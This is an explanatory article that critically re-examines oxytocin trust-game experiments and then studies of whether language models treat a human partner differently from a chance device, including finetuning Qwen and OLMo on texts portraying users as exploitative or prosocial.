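The researchers also checked whether mood or generosity could explain the result. The men filled in a questionnaire about mood and calmness before taking the spray and again just before playing, and oxytocin made no detectable difference to either. A change in mood should in any case have affected both games. Trustees who had taken oxytocin did not return more than those who had taken the placebo, which counts against a general rise in generosity.

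After each transfer, the investor stated how much he expected back. Men who had taken oxytocin did not expect significantly more than men who had taken the placebo. If this result is right, oxytocin made them more willing to depend on a stranger without improving their opinion of him, so even a clear effect on trust would not show that their expectations had changed.

But the comparison may have missed a change in expectations, because it matched men given oxytocin with men given a placebo who had sent the same amount. If oxytocin makes a man more optimistic and he sends 12 units instead of 8, the analysis compares him with placebo investors who also sent 12 and were probably already optimistic. His expectations will look similar to theirs even though oxytocin has raised them.

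Kosfeld and colleagues suggest that oxytocin helps people overcome betrayal aversion. Investors who sent all 12 units instead of 4 or 8 earned slightly less on average and were more likely to get a very low return, so they took an extra risk with a stranger for no financial gain. But betrayal aversion alone cannot explain why men who had taken oxytocin sent more to trustees than to the project, where nobody could betray them. The researchers suggest that investors also like to increase the total that the two players share. They acknowledge that this motive could not operate in the risk experiment, which had no second player.

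The lack of a second player means that if oxytocin strengthened investors' desire to increase the total, or made them more generous, the result would look the same as an increase in trust. The lack of a second player does not create an interaction effect by itself, because placebo investors in the trust game could also want to increase the total, and a motive equally strong in both groups cancels out.

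### Is the difference between the games real?

Kosfeld and colleagues found a significant effect in the trust game but not in the risk experiment, and concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust. That conclusion depends on the interaction effect, which they did not report. The following calculation uses their published averages, standard deviations and group sizes, with a normal approximation, which treats chance variation in the result as following a bell curve.

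interaction effect = (9.6 − 8.1) − (7.5 − 7.5) = 1.5 units

standard error = √(2.8²/29 + 3.1²/29 + 3.3²/31 + 3.4²/30) ≈ 1.16 units

z = 1.5 / 1.16 ≈ 1.3, which gives a two-sided p of about 0.19

The standard error measures how far chance would typically move the result if someone repeated the experiment. The p-value means that if oxytocin had the same effect in both games, a gap of at least 1.5 units in either direction would occur about 19% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%. Because the published averages are rounded, the unrounded gap could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7 units, but z would stay between about 1.1 and 1.5. An analysis of the individual transfers could give a somewhat different p-value, since transfers must fall between 0 and 12 and do not follow a bell curve exactly.

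Two effects of the same size can easily produce a significant result in one game and a null result in the other. By the same approximation, the 95% confidence interval for oxytocin's effect is about 0 to 3 units in the trust game and −1.7 to 1.7 units in the risk experiment. An effect of one unit in both games falls well within both intervals. The risk experiment had too few participants to rule out an effect as large as the one in the trust game, so it did not show that oxytocin leaves gambling unchanged.

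This problem is common in oxytocin research. *Revisiting non-significant effects of intranasal oxytocin using equivalence tests* re-examined 34 non-significant effects from one laboratory's unpublished data. In 73.5% of cases, the data were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect.

Kosfeld and colleagues also compared the two games in other ways. Among men who had taken oxytocin, those in the trust game sent 2.1 units more than those in the risk experiment, a significant difference. But among men who had taken the placebo, those in the trust game also sent 0.6 units more, which oxytocin cannot explain. Subtracting 0.6 from 2.1 gives 1.5 again, the interaction effect. In another test, the four groups taken together differed significantly, but this does not show whether oxytocin's effect was larger in one game than in the other.

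Even the effect in the trust game was borderline. Its p-value of 0.029 came from a one-sided test, which can detect only an effect in the predicted direction. Nave and colleagues calculated a two-sided p-value of 0.057.

Detecting an interaction takes a large experiment because the estimate combines four group averages, each with its own error. Kosfeld and colleagues would have needed about 140 investors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 1.5 units. With about 30, they had roughly a one in four chance. The experiment is therefore consistent with a specific effect on trust but is weak evidence for one.

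### Does oxytocin raise transfers at all?

Nave and colleagues found six further experiments that had tested oxytocin in the trust game. Together with the original, these included 481 people and showed an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.51 in the original alone. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.28, so the data were compatible with no effect or a small one.

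They also questioned whether enough oxytocin from a nasal spray reaches the brain. They knew of only one study that had found raised levels in people's spinal fluid after a spray. That study had three treated participants and one control, and the rise appeared only after 75 minutes, later than most researchers run their tests.

One defence of the original finding was that oxytocin might need some social contact to work, and that the repeats had left this out. In the 2005 experiment, the men had spent five minutes in a rest area where they could talk to others at their table. Declerck, Boone and colleagues (2020), in *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*, tested this explanation with 677 men in Germany and Belgium. Some stayed in private cubicles throughout. The others first sat together in groups of eight, and the experimenters told them that they would play with someone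 from their group. The researchers' main prediction, registered in advance, was that oxytocin would raise trust more among the men who had met.

Oxytocin did not clearly increase the amount the men sent. Those in cubicles sent about 0.5 units more with oxytocin than with the placebo, a difference that could easily be chance, and those who had met sent about 0.1 units less. Sitting together may have been awkward, since Declerck and colleagues report in their essay *Oxytocin and Trust* that the men who had met felt less connected to one another than those who had not.

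The participants also guessed which spray they had taken, and their guesses made no difference to how much they sent. This does not contradict the findings of Yan, Yong and colleagues, who taught their participants what oxytocin was supposed to do and led them to believe they were getting it.

Declerck and colleagues did find one group that seemed to respond to oxytocin. Among men who stayed in cubicles and had scored low on a questionnaire about general trust in others two weeks earlier, oxytocin raised transfers by 1.3 units. The researchers had not predicted this and warned that it needed confirmation, because searching enough subgroups will usually turn up an effect by chance.

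A more recent replication with 211 participants, *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior* by Kroll, Schruers and colleagues, found no effect. The researchers also used an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect falls within a range that researchers consider negligible. The test was inconclusive on their own data, but when they added 321 participants from Declerck and colleagues' study, the effect fell within that range. They found no sign that the effect depended on how trusting people were to begin with, but that is also an interaction effect, and 211 participants may be too few to detect one.

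Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2026) tested the unexpected subgroup result in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*. They registered the hypothesis in advance, recruited 359 men with low trust scores, and kept the game completely anonymous. Men who took oxytocin sent about 15% more than men who took the placebo, a significant difference. Adding 219 low-trust men from an earlier study raised the estimate to 16.9%, but the 15% is the better guide because it uses only data collected after the team had fixed its prediction. Within the low-trust group, the effect was no larger for the least trusting men. Ernst Fehr, an author of the 2005 experiment, also worked on this study and on Declerck and colleagues' replication.

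Oxytocin therefore probably raises transfers among men who are slow to trust, at least when they play anonymously. The evidence is against a general effect. Few of these experiments have included women, and the results give no reason to expect oxytocin to increase women's trust. In one study that Nave and colleagues reviewed, women sent less after taking oxytocin, and *The impact of oxytocin on emotion recognition and trust* found no effect in young women.

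### Is the increase trust or risk-taking?

The largest and most recent studies did not repeat the part of the 2005 design that separates trust from risk-taking. The table includes two of the experiments that Nave and colleagues reviewed, one led by Thomas Baumgartner and the other by Moïra Mikolajczak.

| Study | Sample | Effect of oxytocin on transfers to a person | Lottery control |
|---|---|---|---|
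| Kosfeld and colleagues | 58 men | 1.5 units more | Yes, with 61 other men |
| Baumgartner's team, 2008 | 49 men | No effect at first | Yes |
| Mikolajczak's team, 2010 | 60 men | More, but only to partners described as reliable | A computer that responded at random |
| Declerck and colleagues | 677 men | No general effect | No, only a score for attitude to risk |
| Kurokawa and colleagues | 96 men | 1.2 units more, not significant | Yes, with the same men and 96 others |
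| Kroll and colleagues | 211 participants | No effect | None reported |
| Vogt and colleagues | 359 low-trust men | About 15% more | None reported |

The score that Declerck and colleagues used can show whether men who like risk send more. It cannot replace a lottery, because it cannot show whether oxytocin makes men take more risks.

Baumgartner's team had the same men play both games in a brain scanner. At first, oxytocin made no difference in either game. After the experimenters told the men, falsely, that half of their partners had betrayed them, the placebo group cut its average transfer from 7.6 to 6.5 units, while the oxytocin group's did not fall. Oxytocin had no effect on the gambles. This suggests that oxytocin may protect trust after a disappointment, but the result was barely significant, and a similar experiment with 40 people did not find the same pattern.

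The men in Mikolajczak's experiment had 50 units and played with imaginary partners and with a computer that responded at random. They sent 27.0 units after oxytocin and 24.5 after the placebo to partners whom the experimenters had made to seem reliable. Oxytocin had no effect on what they sent to partners who seemed unreliable. The largest effect was on what they sent to the computer, and when Nave and colleagues took those transfers into account, oxytocin's effect on trust disappeared. The computer condition was not identical to the one in 2005, but without it the experiment would have looked like evidence that oxytocin increases trust, though only in partners who seem reliable, and does not affect risk-taking.

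Kurokawa, Kinari and colleagues (2021), in *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits*, did test the interaction effect. All 192 participants, male students in Osaka, played the lottery version, in which a computer replaced the trustee, and 96 of them also played the trust game as investors. These 96 men sent more to the computer than to a person, by 2.79 units after the placebo and by 0.98 after oxytocin. The interaction effect was therefore about 1.8 units, slightly more than in 2005, with a one-sided p-value of 0.04 (about 0.08 two-sided). The researchers advise caution because their results were not significant once they corrected for the number of tests.

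The size of this interaction also depends partly on which men happened to be investors. According to the published averages, investors given oxytocin sent about 0.6 units less to the computer than investors given the placebo, and this difference accounts for a third of the interaction. The difference is probably due to chance, because among all 192 men the oxytocin group sent slightly more to the computer.

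The lottery version had another weakness. At least half of the men in each group sent the computer the full 12 units every time, so if oxytocin had made them keener to gamble, they could not have sent more. This limit can produce an interaction effect even if a treatment changes only attitude to risk. To avoid this, researchers need stakes and odds that lead most people to send an intermediate amount in both games.

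None of these lottery controls tested men who score low on trust, the group in whom the effect on transfers is best established. These men may also be unusually cautious with money, and a spray that made them less cautious would raise their transfers too. In the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, Fehr suggests that oxytocin may strengthen the expectation that others will cooperate or reduce the fear of being cheated, but adds that the study did not examine the mechanism. A greater readiness to gamble would explain the extra 15% equally well.

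## Do language models treat a partner differently from a chance device?

Two research teams have given language models a gamble whose outcome depends on a partner in one version and on chance in another. Xie and colleagues ran games copied from human experiments on models from 2022 and 2023. Kumar and colleagues published their results in October 2026 and combined the comparison with a treatment, much as the oxytocin researchers did. Both teams found that models behaved very differently in the two versions, but the differences ran in opposite directions, and both sets of results have possible explanations other than trust.

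### GPT-4 in the human games

Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4 and ten other models, including GPT-3.5 and the open-weight models Llama 2 and Vicuna, on six games. These were the ordinary trust game, a repeated version of it, the dictator game, Bohnet and Zeckhauser's two gambles, and Fetchenhauer and Dunning's choice between a person and an urn. Each model played as 53 invented characters, such as a police officer and a fashion designer, and was told to forget that it was an AI. The results therefore reflect how a model portrays such people as well as how it might act as itself.

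The first pair of gambles used the same payoffs as Bohnet and Zeckhauser. In the trust version, the prompt stated the probability that the trustee would cooperate. In the risky dictator game, the same number was the probability of a chance event, and the other player only received the money.

People in the original study named the lowest probability they would accept. Xie and colleagues thought the models didn't understand this idea well enough to name one, so they asked each character for a yes or no at ten probabilities from 10% to 100%. Characters played by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 took the risk more often as the odds improved, but those played by Vicuna-13b did not.

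The team concluded that GPT-4 perceives risk in a human-like way, but this conclusion concerns how the answers changed with the odds within each game. Betrayal aversion would appear as a gap between the two games, and the team's analysis does not compare them. The human data would also be an awkward benchmark for that comparison, because the human curves come from stated minimums and the models' curves from yes-or-no answers, and the form of the question may change the result even in people.

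In the second pair of gambles, the investor could keep $5 or risk it for a 46% chance of $10. Of GPT-4's characters, 72% took the risk with a person and 21% took it with a bet. The human figures, from Fetchenhauer and Dunning, were 54% and 29%. Most of the other models also took the risk more often with a person, but Vicuna-13b was again the exception. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to a "prosocial preference", an inclination to trust other humans in social settings. They cite it as one reason to think that GPT-4 can stand in for people in simulations.

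In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment, people no longer favoured the person over the chance device when the odds were 80%. The GPT-4 study made this comparison only at 46%, so its results cannot show whether GPT-4's characters would do the same.

### Social wording in the chance version

The prompts that Xie and colleagues published have a more basic problem. In the risky dictator game, they tell the model that the other player "can't make any decisions" and then ask, "Would you trust the other player?" Both answer options are also about trust, although there is nothing to trust the player with. If the model responds partly to the word "trust", it will do so in both versions of the game, and the difference between them will shrink. Finding no difference would therefore be little evidence about whether the model distinguishes a person from chance.

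The wording of the second pair of gambles could exaggerate the difference. In one prompt, the question is whether the model would trust the other player, and in the other it is whether the model should "choose trust or distrust" towards a bet. Trusting a person sounds kind, while trusting a bet sounds foolish. Using "should" instead of "would" may also make the second question read as a request for prudent advice.

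The bet also has no second player. Xie and colleagues describe prosocial preference as the only difference between the two gambles, but generosity can produce the same result without any trust. In the version with a person, keeping the $5 leaves the other player with nothing. Taking the risk at 46% has these average results:

investor: 0.46 × $10 = $4.60

other player: 0.46 × $10 + 0.54 × $20 = $15.40

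Taking the risk costs the investor 40 cents on average, and the other player gains $15.40. A character that cares only about average amounts will take the risk if it values a dollar in the other player's hands at more than about 2.6 cents of its own (0.40 / 15.40). It will refuse the bet, where it would lose the same 40 cents and benefit nobody.

The bet in Xie and colleagues' study didn't pay a second person, which matters because GPT-4 gave away most of its money in the dictator game. The human experiment had the same flaw, but Dunning's group later checked for it with a coin flip that also paid someone else. Xie and colleagues ran no such check, so GPT-4's preference for the person is as much evidence of generosity as of trust.

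### A person and a device with the same record

Kumar and colleagues kept the second player in both versions. Their treatment was synthetic-document finetuning, which is further training on generated texts that present a chosen claim as true. The texts included news articles, policy briefs and forum threads about how people use AI chatbots. Besides the set that portrayed users as exploitative, the team made one that portrayed them as mostly trying to help others, with the same tasks in both. In one policy brief, for example, researchers used AI literature reviews to make findings accessible to the public, while in its counterpart they used them to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders.

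The team trained three copies of Qwen3-32B on each set of texts. Below, "prosocial" refers to the copies trained on the favourable texts, and "antisocial" refers to those trained on the unfavourable texts. Each copy then played the trust game with $10.

The prompt could include a record of the other player's exchanges with ten earlier participants. A reciprocal record showed substantial returns, and an exploitative record showed very small ones. In the device version, the prompt displayed the same amounts, but a random device decided the return. The stakes were also the same, and whatever the device did not return still went to another participant.

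The average transfers in dollars, including those of the original Qwen3-32B without the extra training, were as follows.

| Model | Person, reciprocal record | Device, reciprocal record | Person, exploitative record | Device, exploitative record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial copies | about 8.6 | 8.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Antisocial copies | 7.26 | 8.98 | 0.08 | 7.19 |
| Original model | 6.21 | 5.13 | 3.93 | 3.64 |

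After an exploitative record, the antisocial copies sent almost nothing to a person and most of their money to a device. The interaction effect compares the two kinds of training in both versions:

interaction effect = (4.3 − 0.08) − (5.4 − 7.19) = 4.22 + 1.79 ≈ $6.0

The antisocial copies sent less than the prosocial copies to the person but more to the device. If the unfavourable texts had only made them more cautious about uncertain payoffs, they would have sent less to both. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the difference depends on who controls the return, and that the antisocial copies are not uniformly less willing to transfer money. Their numbers support that conclusion for Qwen. The least stable antisocial average, $7.19, has a standard error of $1.03 across the three training runs, which is small beside the $6 interaction, although three runs are few. After a reciprocal record,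 the same calculation gives an interaction of only about $1.4.

The original model hardly distinguished between the person and the device. It sent the person $0.29 more than the device after an exploitative record and $1.08 more after a reciprocal one. The experiment shows that training can make a model treat people and devices very differently, but it gives little evidence that Qwen3-32B does so without that training.

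After an exploitative record, the antisocial copies sent $3.85 less than the original model to a person and $3.55 more to a device. Nearly half of the change in the gap between person and device was in the device condition, which was the control, although the finetuning texts described people's motives and gave no obvious reason to favour random devices. The prosocial copies also sent more than the original to devices, whatever the record. Finetuning on either set of texts may have made the model more willing to send money in general, and the antisocial copies then withheld it from people who had behaved badly.

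### Why send $7 to a device that pays back so little?

Sending $7.19 to a device with an exploitative record loses money if that record predicts future returns. Suppose the device returns 20 cents for each dollar. The model would finish with about $4.25, instead of the $10 it would have kept by sending nothing. An investor who wanted money would send nothing, and a cautious one would have even more reason to do so.

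The antisocial copies may have largely ignored the device's record. Replacing a reciprocal record with an exploitative one cut their transfers to a person by $7.18, but their transfers to a device by only $1.79. The prosocial copies cut their transfers by $4.3 to a person and $3.5 to a device. The original model responded little in either case, with cuts of about $2.3 to a person and $1.5 to a device.

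The word "random" might lead a model to ignore the record. A model might take it to mean that the device could return any amount from nothing to the full tripled sum with equal probability. The average return would then be $1.50 for each dollar sent, so sending money would be a good bet whatever had happened before. If the antisocial copies read the prompt this way, they would have seen the device as a favourable gamble and the person as an unfavourable one, even though the displayed payouts matched. Some versions of Qwen3-32B can use the device's record, since copies trained on texts about misbehaving AI sent $7.27 after a reciprocal record and $1.19 after an exploitative one.

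The result still matters under this explanation. A model that treats a person's past conduct as a sign of future conduct, but treats a device's past payouts as noise, is distinguishing between agents and chance. Such a model could still treat two gambles alike whenever it assigned them the same odds. The $6 interaction would then come from different forecasts and would not require any special reluctance to depend on a person.

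To decide between these accounts, researchers need to know what the copies expected from the device. Kumar and colleagues measured expectations by asking the model what a full transfer would bring back. They offered it five ranges and averaged the midpoints, weighted by the probability the model gave to each range. For Qwen, they report these forecasts only for people, AI users and AI agents. In a replication on another model, they also charted forecasts for the device, but they based their explanation of the difference between person and device on transfers.

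The project's materials include a closer control, a set of 72 lotteries matched to 72 trust scenarios. The team used both sets in a test of the models' internal activity, with one prompt for a forecast and another for a decision in each case. The test's transfer score averages only the trust scenarios. Comparing forecasts and decisions across both sets would show whether the copies treated a person and a lottery differently when they forecast the same return from each.

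The transfers to people are also hard to interpret as sensible forecasts. After three exploitative exchanges, both kinds of copy sent the person nothing. After ten, the prosocial copies sent $4.3, although seven more bad exchanges should not improve anyone's opinion of a partner. That $4.3 accounts for almost all of the $4.22 difference between the two kinds of copy in their treatment of an exploitative person.

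### Generosity towards whom?

Generosity could also explain some of the money sent to the device. The device returned little, so most of the tripled transfer would go to the other participant, who could receive up to $21.57 from a transfer of $7.19. A model that gives weight to other people's gains might therefore send money even at an expected loss to itself.

A general wish to give cannot explain the whole pattern, because it would also have raised transfers to the exploitative person, who received eight cents. But that person had kept other participants' money, while the participant paired with the device had harmed nobody. A copy could give freely to the innocent participant and refuse to give to the exploitative one, whatever it expected back from either. It would then be using information about the other player to judge what that player deserved, not to predict a return.

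Kumar and colleagues measured giving with the dictator game. The original model gave nothing. The prosocial copies gave more to an AI user, on average, than the antisocial copies did. The antisocial copies gave an average of $3.02 to a person (standard error $2.29) and $0.87 to an AI user (standard error $0.87). There were three antisocial copies and none could give less than zero, so an average equal to its standard error means that one copy gave the AI user about $2.60 and the other two gave practically nothing. The same texts therefore produced copies that differed greatly in generosity.

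This variation makes it risky to subtract gifts from transfers, as Cox did with people. In the trust game, the antisocial copies sent $3.47 to a stranger with no record, compared with $1.54 for the original model. Subtracting the dictator gifts reverses the order, leaving $0.45 for the antisocial copies and $1.54 for the original. That fits the beliefs the texts were meant to instil, but the $0.45 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the gift, and the dictator game used an earlier set of prompts. A clearer test would give the recipient in the dictator game an exploitative record. If the antisocial copies gave that person nothing but gave freely to someone with no record, their refusal to send money in the trust game could be explained without any expectation about returns.

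### The result on a second model

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, another open-weight model, with the same texts and amount of training. After an exploitative record, the antisocial copies of OLMo sent $1.5 to a person and $3.5 to a device. They favoured the device by $2.0, compared with $7.1 for the antisocial copies of Qwen.

The prosocial copies of OLMo sent $6.5 to the same device, $3.0 more than the antisocial copies. In Qwen, the antisocial copies had sent more than the prosocial ones. That reversal was the clearest evidence against a uniform change in willingness to part with money, but it did not replicate in OLMo.

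The antisocial copies of OLMo sent less than the prosocial copies both to an unfamiliar person ($1.1 compared with $3.4) and to the device with an exploitative record. A general reluctance to send money could produce both differences, so it could account for part of what looks like distrust. It would not explain why the antisocial copies sent more to the device than to a person with the same record, so something about the person probably mattered too.

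The forecasts do not explain OLMo's transfers to unfamiliar people. The antisocial copies predicted they would get $13.2 back if they sent the full $10, slightly more than the $12.6 the prosocial copies predicted, but they sent only about a third as much as the prosocial copies. Either they did not use the forecast when deciding, or something else outweighed it.

### Changing only the partner's label

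Many experiments with language models vary the description of the partner but have no lottery control. The prompt might describe the partner as a human in one condition and an AI in the other. These experiments show that models respond to how a partner is described, but they are weaker evidence about trust than a comparison between a person and a chance device.

If a model's trust decisions depend only on risk, it should treat a person and a lottery alike when both offer the same payoffs at the same known odds. This account makes no such prediction for partners labelled "human" and "AI", so neither a label effect nor its absence settles whether the model is modelling an agent. A model might believe that humans return more than AIs and respond to the label without considering either partner's aims, as it would with two slot machines that had different payout rates. Equally, a model might think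 carefully about both partners, expect the same of them and show no label effect.

For a language model, "person" and "random device" are also just descriptions in a prompt. The comparison is stronger only if the prompt fixes the odds and payoffs and the model takes them as given. If the model ignores the stated record, the comparison again tests only how it responds to the labels.

Kumar and colleagues ran one of the better-controlled label comparisons because they kept the partner's record the same across labels. After ten reciprocal exchanges, the antisocial copies of Qwen sent $7.26 to a person but $3.66 to someone described as a regular user of AI assistants. The prosocial copies sent about $8.6 to both. The distrust was strongest towards AI users, the group the unfavourable texts had described. A general dislike of risk cannot easily explain this, since the displayed payouts were identical.

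It is less clear that a lower forecast explains it. Both kinds of copy expected about $15 back from an AI user with this record if they sent $10. The original model's forecasts were also a poor guide to how it treated different labels. With no record, it expected more back from an AI agent than from a person ($14.48 versus $11.30), but it sent the agent less ($1.04 versus $1.54).

The direction of a label's effect also varies by model. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The prompt described the responder as either a person or an AI model. Calling the responder a person raised the share offered by 27 percentage points for a DeepSeek model and by 7 for GPT-5 mini, but lowered it by 24 for Google's Gemma 3.

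The larger of two Llama models offered a person about 22 points less than it offered an AI when it decided on its own behalf, but it recommended offering a person about 15 points more than an AI when it advised a human. The responder's label changed in the same way in both cases, so a fixed attitude towards people cannot explain both results.

Even if models consistently offered more to people in this game, the difference could reflect a prediction that people reject low offers, a preference for people to have the money, or the tendency of texts about people to mention fair splits. Many of the models' written reasons concerned the danger of rejection, but Araujo and Uhlig warn that such reasons do not reliably show how a model arrived at its offer.

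The way researchers ask the question can also reverse a label effect. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they trusted a human expert and an algorithm for 27 tasks. All eight rated the human higher, by about 5 to 31 points on average. Calling the algorithm an "expert algorithm" raised its rating, and calling it an "LLM agent" lowered it.

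The researchers then showed the models ten predictions from a human and ten from an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and each was the better one in half of the trials. A model that followed the evidence would have chosen the algorithm half the time. When the task was predicting students' performance, the models chose the algorithm in 69.9% of trials. Their preference for it was weakest when the task was diagnosing heart disease, where they chose it in 52.8% of trials and the human in 34.6%. The main results come from models available in mid-2024, so the size of the bias may be different in current ones.

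These bets concern competence. A model can prefer an algorithm's predictions because it associates algorithms with accuracy, without expecting either predictor to treat it well or badly. In a trust game, the labels "human" and "AI" may prompt similar assumptions about skill, which are irrelevant to whether the partner will return the money.

Some labels give a model information beyond the kind of partner it has. *The AI in the Mirror* describes a group-contribution game in which models were told either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing against themselves. A model that believes the second description could predict its partner by working out what it would do in the partner's place, or it could just be responding to its own name. A change in its contributions would not distinguish between these explanations.

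Small differences in wording can confound a comparison between partners, even when the labels look simple. Xie and colleagues found that most of their models sent more money to humans than to other language models. Compared with its usual amount, Vicuna-33b sent $0.40 more to a human and $0.84 less to a language model. To create the human partner, the team added a sentence to the character's description saying that the other player was a real person. To create the AI partner, they rewrote the rules of the game, called the partner a "complicated" LLM and referred to it as "it". Vicuna-33b may have sent less because its partner was an AI or because the prompt described the partner as "complicated".

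## How can one tell whether a model is using expectations about its partner?

If a model is using expectations about its partner, its forecasts of the partner's behaviour should change with the evidence about the partner, and its choices should change with those forecasts. Its choices should also change when the partner's incentives change, even if the partner has not yet acted differently. Researchers have to check for these patterns because the size of the model's transfer alone does not show whether it is using such expectations.

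Someone who treats the trustee purely as a gamble can show some of these signs too. A careless gambler stakes about the same amount whatever the odds, but a careful one keeps track of past payouts and stakes more when they have been good.

| What changes | Investor who models the trustee | Careful gambler | Careless gambler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trustee's past returns | Forecast changes | Forecast changes | Nothing changes |
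| The investor's own forecast | Transfer changes | Transfer changes | Nothing changes |
| The trustee's incentives, with the same past returns | Forecast and transfer change at once | Nothing changes until new returns come in | Nothing changes |

Suppose trustees who receive $15 have usually kept it all, and the experimenter announces a $10 fine for any trustee who returns less than $7. A trustee who keeps everything now ends up with $5, while one who returns $7 ends up with $8. An investor who thinks about the trustee's choice will expect $7 back. The careful gambler, who relies only on past returns, still expects nothing.

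Only a test that changes the incentives can distinguish social modelling from careful risk-taking. Tests of forecasts and choices are still useful, because if a model fails them, its view of the partner probably has little influence on what it sends.

### Learning from the partner's record

The statistical model that Yan and colleagues used shows how far a forecast should move. It describes an investor's initial expectation with two numbers, α and β, which work like dollars she has already seen trustees return and keep. After new exchanges, she should expect this share back:

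(α + dollars returned) / (α + β + dollars received)

In human trust games, trustees return 37% of what they receive on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. A beta distribution with an α of about 6.3 and a β of about 10.7 has the same mean and standard deviation. If an investor with that expectation sees five trustees receive $75 in total and return $60, her forecast should rise to 72%. If they return only $15, it should fall to 23%. The formula counts every dollar as separate evidence, although the five trustees made only five decisions, so a sensible investor might change her forecast less.

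To find the expectations that models start with, Yan and colleagues turned each forecast into five new imaginary exchanges, showed these to the model, asked for another forecast, and repeated this 30 times. If a forecaster follows the formula, the starting point gradually stops affecting the sequence, which then reflects only the forecaster's initial expectation. Among 20 models tested between November 2025 and January 2026, GPT-4.1 came closest to the human pattern, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected trustees to return less than people do. Every model's sequences settled on a stable pattern whatever the starting point. This does not show that the forecasts followed the evidence, because the sequences would settle even sooner if a model ignored the exchanges.

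Repeated games test learning more directly. Hang, Ling and Liu (*Human Behavior and Emerging Technologies*) compared 100 people with ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in a 50-round trust game. The people adjusted their trust to how trustworthy their partner was, and unexpected gains affected them about as much as violations did. Each model played in its own fixed way and hardly adapted to what had happened.

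*Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless* describes a similar 50-round experiment in which ChatGPT-3.5 was the only model tested. The model did not distinguish trustworthy from untrustworthy partners, but it consistently favoured partners described as human over those described as AI. People adjusted their trust even when they had a new partner every round, so they were learning about partners in general as well as about individuals.

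These results are evidence against social modelling, but they don't show that the models were weighing a gamble either. A careful gambler would have learned a lot from 50 rounds, whereas the models' behaviour looks more like a fixed response to the description of the game. All three models are also old (ChatGPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and the other two from 2024), and none was built to reason at length before answering.

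Newer models adapted much better in a different game. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models from 2025 with 411 people who had played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against simple computer programs. The models played against the same programs. Some programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the other player's last move. Others looked for patterns in the player's moves and played to counter the next one. Against the fixed-rule programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. The open-weight GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the games went on.

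To explain the difference, the team used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a short program to improve its score. Programs scored well if they were simple and accurately predicted a player's next move in games they had not been fitted to. For each player, the researchers then picked the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one, and compared these programs across players.

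All the programs included a forecast of the opponent's next move. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played rock, paper and scissors, which takes three numbers. The programs for the two Gemini models counted how often each move came after each previous move, which takes nine, and the one for GPT-5.1 used 27. The extra numbers can help a lot against an opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors. Each move comes up a third of the time, so counting totals reveals nothing to exploit, but a player who counts which move follows which can win nearly every round.

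Wang and colleagues call this more sophisticated opponent modelling, but they present the programs as hypotheses about how the players decide, not as proven mechanisms. The human program describes an average person, and experts might differ. The results show that the stronger models are good at learning from a record, but counting which result follows which would work just as well on a faulty roulette wheel. None of the programs includes the possibility that the opponent is predicting the player in return.

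No model took part in both the 50-round trust game and the rock-paper-scissors study, so the different results could come from the models or from the games. The models' age probably matters. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of ten-round rock-paper-scissors in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play and GPT-4 showed only basic opponent modelling. The games also reward different things. Spotting patterns is the only way to win consistently at rock-paper-scissors, while a model may keep sending the same amount in a trust game out of generosity.

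Models may also cope with some kinds of change better than others. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested models against 240 standard strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. The models noticed within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy, but they were worse than people at adapting to changes in the game's environment.

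### Acting on expectations

A model may forecast its partner's behaviour accurately without using the forecast. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, for example, two kinds of OLMo copies expected nearly the same return from a stranger, but one kind sent about three times as much as the other.

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* tested whether models' behaviour matched their stated beliefs, using Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024. The researchers asked each model how traits such as age, education and openness affect trust. They then had it play the investor as 50 characters and checked whether the characters it had called more trusting sent more money.

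Agreement was measured with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The median across nine traits ranged from 0.00 to 0.83, depending on the model and the form of the question. Explaining the rules of the game before asking did not improve agreement overall. The figures are rough because some traits have only two or three possible values. For citizenship, which has two, the correlation can only be 1 or −1.

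The researchers also put a model's stated beliefs into its instructions before it played. Agreement between beliefs and behaviour rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to almost zero for Gemma. When they supplied slightly altered beliefs instead, all three models' behaviour correlated poorly with those beliefs (−0.14 to 0.30). Writing a belief into a prompt therefore does not ensure that a model will act on it.

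In a game of several rounds, the models also had to predict how much they would send to trustees who always returned $1, $3 or $5. Their errors mostly grew as the predictions extended further ahead, from one round to six.

All these beliefs were about investors, either a type of person or the character the model was playing, rather than about what the trustee would return. A model could represent exactly how trusting its character was supposed to be without any expectation about the trustee, so the study does not directly test whether transfers follow expectations about a partner.

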